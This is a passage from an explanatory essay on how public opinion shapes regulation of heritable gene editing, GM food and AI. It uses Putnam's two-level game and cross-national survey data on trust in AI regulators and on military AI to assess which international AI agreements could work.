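Timing is part of the reason. Germany passed its ban in 1990 and the Council of Europe adopted its convention in 1997, long before CRISPR and before anyone had asked the public in these countries about it. Lawmakers were thinking of cloning and eugenics, which remain unpopular. A ban also takes almost nothing away from voters while no safe treatment exists. Even if one did, few couples would need it, because embryo testing already works for most.

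The gap between the bans and public opinion may also be smaller than it appears from the figures. Someone can think it appropriate to cure a baby and still want a ban until the method is safe. Many respondents may also have pictured a newborn instead of an embryo. Laws and opinion match on enhancement, which most publics reject and no country explicitly allows.

Lawmakers can relax a ban, as the United Kingdom did for mitochondrial donation. In this treatment, doctors use a donor's egg to replace faulty mitochondria, small structures in cells that carry their own DNA. A daughter born this way can pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA to her children. Patient groups and scientists campaigned for the treatment, the fertility regulator consulted the public, and in 2015 the House of Commons approved it by 382 votes to 128. Parliament kept the ban on altering the DNA in an embryo's nucleus. Public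 support probably made the vote easier, but Parliament had a reason to hold it because families with a known disease were asking for a specific treatment.

### When opinion shaped the rules

Public opinion had the most influence when people cared enough to change what they bought or how they voted. In 1999, European supermarkets feared losing customers over GM food. Large majorities of Americans told pollsters they wanted labels on GM food, but for years few acted on it. Political scientists describe this as a difference in salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Heritable editing became salient for a few weeks in 2018, but the outrage supported bans that most countries already had.

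Organised campaigns turn a widely held view into political pressure. *Technological revolution meets policy and the market* (2003) partly attributes the difference between European and American GM rules to how well each side's interest groups could act together. In California, voters narrowly rejected a 2012 proposal to label GM food after food and seed companies spent about $46 million opposing it, roughly five times what its supporters spent. Both sides also organised in the EU in 2026, but opponents of the new law no longer had enough governments on their side. Friends of the Earth Europe's *EU vote on new GMOs* (2026) urged ministers to keep safety checks and labels, while a coalition of 30 farming and food organisations supported the law, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026).

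Through trade, the public's preferences in one country can affect what producers grow or make in another. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a GM wheat intended for North America after farmers there warned that European and Japanese buyers would refuse it. Americans' own views of GM food had little effect on the decision. A large market with strict rules can therefore influence producers everywhere when a good is traded internationally.

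Patients can get around a national ban on a medical treatment by travelling to a country that allows it. In 2016 an American doctor announced the birth of a boy after a form of mitochondrial donation, which his team had completed in Mexico because US rules didn't allow it. Heritable editing could spread in the same way, so a single government that allowed it could weaken a ban that nearly all others support.

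For public opinion to shape the rules, voters also need a way to influence lawmaking. In the EU, a few governments that answered to worried voters could delay approvals for all member states. Swiss voters imposed a moratorium on growing GM crops in a 2005 referendum, and their parliament has repeatedly extended it. In the US, Vermont's legislature passed a GM labelling law in 2014, but Congress replaced it two years later with a weaker national rule that lets companies provide the information through a code shoppers must scan.

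## What national differences mean for international AI rules

The dispute over GM food shows that a government bargaining with other countries also has to satisfy people at home. In 1988 the American political scientist Robert Putnam described this as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with each other at one level and seek support at home at the other. The domestic groups they have to win over include legislators, party leaders, industries and voters. Putnam used the term "win-set" for all the agreements that a country's domestic groups would accept. A deal has to be in every country's win-set, so the public in each country can widen or narrow the range of possible deals.

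### An example with three countries

Suppose countries P, Q and R are negotiating a treaty on AI. Its strictness runs from 0, meaning no rules, to 10, meaning a ban on training more capable systems. Today's voluntary promises count as 2 and will continue if the talks fail. Each voter has a preferred strictness and supports any treaty that is closer to it than today's rules are. Someone who prefers 5 is three points away from today's rules, so she would accept anything between 2 and 8. For anyone who wants stricter rules than today's, the limit is:

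strictest acceptable treaty = 2 × preferred strictness − 2

If a simple majority decides, the limit depends on the median voter, the one in the middle when voters are ranked by how strict a limit they want.

| Country | Median voter prefers | Acceptable treaties |
|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 2 to 10 |
| Q | 4.5 | 2 to 7 |
| R | 3 | 2 to 4 |

P and Q could agree on any treaty with a strictness of up to 7, but the strictest treaty all three would accept is 4. Including R could therefore make the treaty up to three points less strict, which may be worthwhile if R is home to companies that could otherwise ignore the rules. All three median voters want stricter rules than today's, so some agreement is possible despite their differences. If R's median voter preferred 1.5, R would accept only treaties between 1 and 2.

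Voting rules at home also matter. In the US, for example, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Suppose Q needs the support of two-thirds of its voters, and a third of them prefer a strictness below 3.5. Q's limit then falls from 7 to 5. Before, P could hold out for its favourite, 6, but now it can get 5 at most, which is close to what Q's median voter wants. A government that can get few deals approved at home can therefore get better terms, as long as some deal is still possible.

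Negotiators can also widen a win-set by offering the other country something in return. If P gave R access to advanced computer chips, and R's median voter valued this as much as two points on the scale, R would accept a treaty as strict as 6.

Putnam's main example was a 1978 summit in Bonn, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. Some officials in each country already wanted these policies but could not get them adopted without foreign pressure. Most disagreement about AI is among people in the same country, so negotiators should be able to find allies in every country.

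### Trust in the EU, the US and China

People may want strict AI rules but not want a foreign power to write or enforce them. The table shows the median shares who trusted and distrusted the EU, the U.S. and China to regulate AI effectively. The 2025 figures come from Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, which covers 25 countries, and the 2026 figures are from the 2026 survey, as reported by The News International.

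| Regulator | Trust, 25 countries, 2025 | Distrust, 25 countries, 2025 | Trust, seven middle-income countries, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 35% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 43% |

The two surveys don't show that China has overtaken the EU worldwide. In 2026 people trusted China more than the EU or the US in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem, but the 2025 survey included none of these places. *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), published by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, presents the result as a lead among 12 countries and regions, a minority of the 37 countries surveyed.

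Still, China's reputation seems to be improving. Pew's Moira Fagan linked the 2026 result to increasingly favourable views of China in many middle-income countries. In another part of the 2026 survey, Pew Research Center interviewed 42,151 people in 36 countries. Most of these publics had a better opinion of China than of the US, as Miner (2026) reports in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S*. Nearly half of the countries are middle-income, where China's advantage is largest, according to Asia Times. The US still had the better image in six countries, including India, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea. Ruberry (2026), in *Global survey finds sinking trust in US, Chinese leadership*, describes a different survey that found trust in both powers was falling.

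None of the three powers, the EU, the US and China, has the trust of most people in every country. In 2025, about seven in ten Germans and Dutch people trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with about four in ten Greeks and Italians, and a third or fewer people in Mexico, Argentina and Brazil. At least six in ten people in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the US, but most European publics did not. Only 13% of Americans and 7% of Japanese people trusted China.

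Kenyans, Nigerians and Indonesians tended to trust all three powers, so they might accept rules from any of them. But between a third and a half of people in these countries had heard nothing about AI, so their answers may reflect general goodwill toward those powers.

Even well-informed people seem to judge a foreign power more than its AI rules. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the US trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. In Australia, 53% of people on the political right trusted the US, compared with 15% on the left. This trust could change after an election or a trade dispute, even if the AI rules stayed the same.

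People don't always trust a country they think is good at building AI. In Public First's 15-country poll, people saw China as ahead in AI capability, but China drew both strong trust and strong distrust, according to The Next Web. Among people outside the US, 19% said they didn't trust an American model.

### How divided publics could block agreement

A treaty that slowed AI development would be hardest to defend in countries where people expect the most from AI. In Ipsos' 2026 survey, Chinese respondents were far more likely than Canadians to expect AI to help their economy. A government whose citizens hope AI will bring new jobs and better schools may see limits on it as a way for rich countries to protect their lead.

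People in different countries also disagree about how urgent the problem is. In a nine-country survey reported in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026), 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already harming society, compared with 35% of continental Europeans. People who don't yet see harm have less reason to accept rules that raise costs or slow progress.

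People in two countries may be equally worried about AI but want different rules. A Filipino who fears losing her job might want retraining or limits on automation. A treaty on testing powerful models for dangerous abilities would do little for her, although it might satisfy a Canadian who fears that humans will lose control of AI.

This case holds only if enthusiasm for AI means a preference for loose rules. Someone who likes AI may still want a regulator to check it, so surveys of excitement and worry can't be used to place countries on the strictness scale in the example. Many people also have no firm view. Dessewffy reports that between 41% and 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or answered "don't know" when asked about AI's merits. Governments in these countries may have more room to negotiate than average opinion suggests.

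### Agreement beneath the divisions

Majorities in very different countries often give the same answer to survey questions about rules. In the University of Melbourne's survey of 47 countries, about three-quarters of people wanted international laws on AI. Dessewffy finds that people in the nine countries mostly want regulation rather than bans.

People across countries agree most clearly that companies should have to disclose their use of AI. In Ipsos' 2026 survey, the share who thought so ranged from 68% in Japan to 91% in Indonesia, a spread of 23 percentage points, compared with 57 for excitement about AI products. Indonesians are also among the most excited about AI in Ipsos' surveys, so enthusiasm for AI doesn't rule out wanting rules for it.

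The range is narrow partly because all the figures are high. The earlier formula for the between-country share of variation gives about 4% for disclosure, the same as for nervousness, so by that measure countries aren't unusually united on disclosure. But for an agreement, it matters more that most people in every country support disclosure, and even in Japan more than two-thirds do. Habits in answering surveys might raise Indonesia's figure or lower Japan's, but they are unlikely to have created majorities in all 32 countries.

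Several governments already require companies to disclose some uses of AI. China has required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video since September 2025. South Korea has had labelling rules since January 2026 and India since February 2026. The EU requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious. These laws differ in what must be labelled and how, so a company operating in several countries may need more than one labelling system. Governments could adopt a shared technical standard even if they disagree about whether AI is good for society.

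Support for disclosure may be so high because it seems to have no drawbacks. Few people would object to a label, but some might if checking it made a service slower or more expensive. A general question about international laws may also draw high support because respondents can each imagine rules they would like. They might disagree once a treaty named an inspector or limited what their own country's companies could build.

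Surveys about treaties or pauses have mostly covered one country at a time. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed at all. To learn whether people in different countries would accept a joint pause, researchers would have to ask the same question in many countries, describe the drawbacks of pausing, and vary whether rival countries would pause too. Someone who supports a pause that includes China may reject one that binds only American companies.

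### Military AI in nine countries

Rivalry matters most when armies use AI. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, analysed an online survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries (the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland). Ipsos conducted it in January 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". Three involved no lethal force:

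- analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes;
- recommending safe evacuation routes;
- controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications.

The other three did:

- identifying possible targets for air strikes;
- suggesting ways to attack during combat;
- detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention.

In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones, and they rated the last use lowest. Even so, its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. The question described a defensive system, and people might be less accepting of autonomous weapons used to attack. A ban on machines that kill without human control may be the easiest limit on military AI for the public to accept, but these results don't show that most people are demanding one.

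Jungherr and colleagues also asked why countries differ. One possibility is that they contain different mixes of people. People with the same beliefs would then give similar answers wherever they lived, and one country would be more supportive because more of its people thought AI was beneficial. The other possibility is that the same belief leads to support in one country but not in another.

The results mostly favour the first explanation. People who rated AI's benefits one point higher were about 0.45 points more supportive of military AI, after the researchers allowed for other beliefs, age, sex and education. Those who were one point more willing to see their country use military force were 0.17 points more supportive. About 5% of the variation in support was between countries. Allowing for individual differences cut that between-country variance by 48%, lowering the standard deviation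 of the national averages from about 0.28 points to 0.20.

The mix therefore accounts for a substantial part of the national differences. But if Chinese respondents support military AI partly because they expect more benefits from AI in general, the mix doesn't explain why they expect more. The nine countries exclude India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea and Ukraine. National averages on the combined score from all six questions also can't be reliably compared, because that score failed the test of measurement invariance, although the separate scores for lethal and non-lethal uses passed.

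The structure of attitudes also varied somewhat between countries, mainly in how trust in the major powers was linked to support for military AI. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia more were more supportive of military AI, while trust in Russia had no clear link with support in the other five countries. Some people in the first four countries might accept limits on military AI only if Russia did too.

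People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, by about 0.10 points for each additional point of perceived risk. Jungherr and colleagues had expected the opposite. One explanation they offer is that people who think AI is powerful and dangerous don't want their own army to be without it while rivals develop it. If so, worry about AI could increase support for an arms race when there is no treaty, but also support for a treaty that limits both sides.

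### Opinion and policy in late 2026

If public opinion largely determined policy, AI rules would be strictest where people are most worried. The table compares five places. Its concern figures show the share of people in Pew's surveys who are more concerned than excited about AI.

| Place | Public opinion | Main rules on AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% mainly concerned (2026) | No comprehensive federal law; voluntary commitments and some state laws |
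| European Union | From 29% mainly concerned in Germany to 50% in Italy (2025) | Binding AI Act, with some parts postponed |
| China | 83% excited about AI products (Ipsos, 2026, online) | Binding rules on public chatbots and labels |
| South Korea | 16% mainly concerned (2025) | Binding AI law since January 2026, with modest fines |
| Japan | 28% mainly concerned (2025) | AI law without penalties |

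Of the five countries, the one whose public is most worried about AI has no comprehensive national AI law, while China, where the public is enthusiastic, and South Korea, where it is relatively relaxed, have binding laws. Five cases can't establish a general rule, but they count against the idea that public worry about AI reliably leads to regulation.

The gap is widest in the United States. Nearly two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, and 40% expect it to make society worse, according to The Next Web. Yet President Trump told foreign leaders in November 2026 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. AI companies had signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. Six of the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters.

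In all 50 American states, more people worry that AI regulation will be too weak than that it will be too strict, according to *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*, a Ukrainian news report by dev.ua on findings from Stanford HAI. Yet only a few states, including California and New York, have passed laws aimed at the largest AI developers. Since opinion leans the same way in every state, something else must explain why most have not passed such laws.

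The US government often justifies light regulation by the need to stay ahead of China. But in June 2026, 33% of Americans said they didn't know which country was more advanced in AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans Think About the Global AI Race*. The US government also has a stronger economic reason than most governments to resist stricter rules, because the companies those rules would affect are mostly American.

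Public worry is unlikely to have caused the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, before the jump in worry that followed ChatGPT's release. The act bans a few uses of AI and sets rules for others according to their risk. Its obligations for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began to apply in August 2025. In 2026 the EU delayed parts of the act, although Ipsos had found no matching fall in worry. Most rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. Despite the delay, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, supported slowing AI development in September 2026 and promised to cooperate on safety with Canada, the UK and other allies, according to The News International.

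China's government both promotes and controls AI. Its rules for public chatbots, in force since August 2023, cover political content as well as safety, so they don't necessarily reflect public demand. Abroad, China presents itself as a supporter of rules that include poorer countries. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Some middle-income countries trust China, which may help it recruit members, but many Americans and Japanese would probably distrust the organization.

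The United Nations offers a less partisan forum. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military uses. The panel reviews evidence but doesn't prescribe policy, and the dialogue can't make binding rules. Even so, the US was one of two countries that voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, while 117 voted in favor.

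International AI summits have produced broad statements. At Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The US and the UK refused to sign the declaration from the Paris summit in 2025. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the US and China, endorsed a declaration, but its commitments were voluntary.

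Governments rarely need a vote at home to agree to a summit declaration or a set of company promises. In Putnam's terms, non-binding agreements let leaders avoid much of the second level, where they must win domestic approval. This makes agreement easier but gives the public less influence than it would have over a treaty. Public opinion therefore explains little about which governments have regulated AI so far. It could matter more if a treaty needed legislators' approval, or if AI became an issue that decided elections.

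### Which agreements could work

All countries could adopt a few minimum rules and let each go further. Disclosure is a natural start because majorities support it everywhere Ipsos asked. Human control over the use of lethal force is another candidate, though governments that rely on military AI may resist even if their publics don't. In the three-country example, a treaty for everyone could be no stricter than 4, and real treaties have the same weakness. The US, the UK, the EU and Japan signed the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, but it exempts national security and gives governments considerable freedom over how to apply it to private companies.

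A weak agreement can become stricter. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 originally required countries to halve their use of some chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Better evidence, cheaper substitutes and money for poorer countries helped governments agree to later amendments phasing the chemicals out. AI has no obvious cheap substitute, so governments may find it harder to tighten a minimum rule after signing it.

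Under mutual recognition, countries keep their own rules but accept some of each other's checks. American and EU regulators already accept many of each other's inspections of medicine factories. A government could likewise accept another's safety test of an AI model instead of repeating it. This requires trust in foreign regulators, but publics don't have to agree on how good AI is for society. Mutual recognition would be easier between Canada and the EU, which most Canadians trust to regulate AI, than between the US and China. An international network of government AI institutes, which includes the US, the UK, the EU and Japan but not China, has already carried out joint tests.

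Mutual recognition is also vulnerable to public disputes. Few people know who inspects medicine factories, so regulators can cooperate without attracting much attention. But Europeans noticed when GM soya arrived under American rules. If an AI model approved abroad caused serious harm, voters might demand that their own regulator retest every model.

A third option is an agreement among the few states that host frontier developers, the companies building the most capable models. Nearly all of these companies are in the US or China, so two governments could cover most of the industry without having to satisfy the public in dozens of countries. Developers also can't relocate as easily as a fertility clinic, because they need enormous data centres and scarce chips. This makes such an agreement more promising for AI than for heritable gene editing. However, once a company has published a model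 for anyone to download, governments can't recall it.

Because so few Americans trust China to regulate AI, an agreement between the two countries would have to rely on verification, such as inspecting data centres or tracking chips. It could begin with something narrow, like the November 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement didn't provide for inspections, and a limit on training models would require much more of both sides. Other countries would also have reason to object if two powers that many of their people distrust settled the rules without them.

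Citizens' assemblies could help governments learn what people would accept after considering the details. Organisers choose participants by lottery and give them evidence from competing experts. Participants question those experts, then make recommendations. Assemblies could be especially useful where many people have no view of AI or have never heard of it. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University ran a similar exercise online, in which about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US discussed how chatbots should behave. However, Meta chose the topic, and participants had no power over governments.

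An assembly can't widen a country's win-set if the rest of the public ignores it. Participants may change their minds after days of discussion that other voters never hear. Ireland addressed this by linking its assembly to a national vote. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens and a chairperson recommended much more liberal abortion laws. A parliamentary committee then examined the proposals, and in a 2018 referendum 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. An international assembly on AI would have no world electorate to vote on its recommendations, so they would have to go back to national parliaments.
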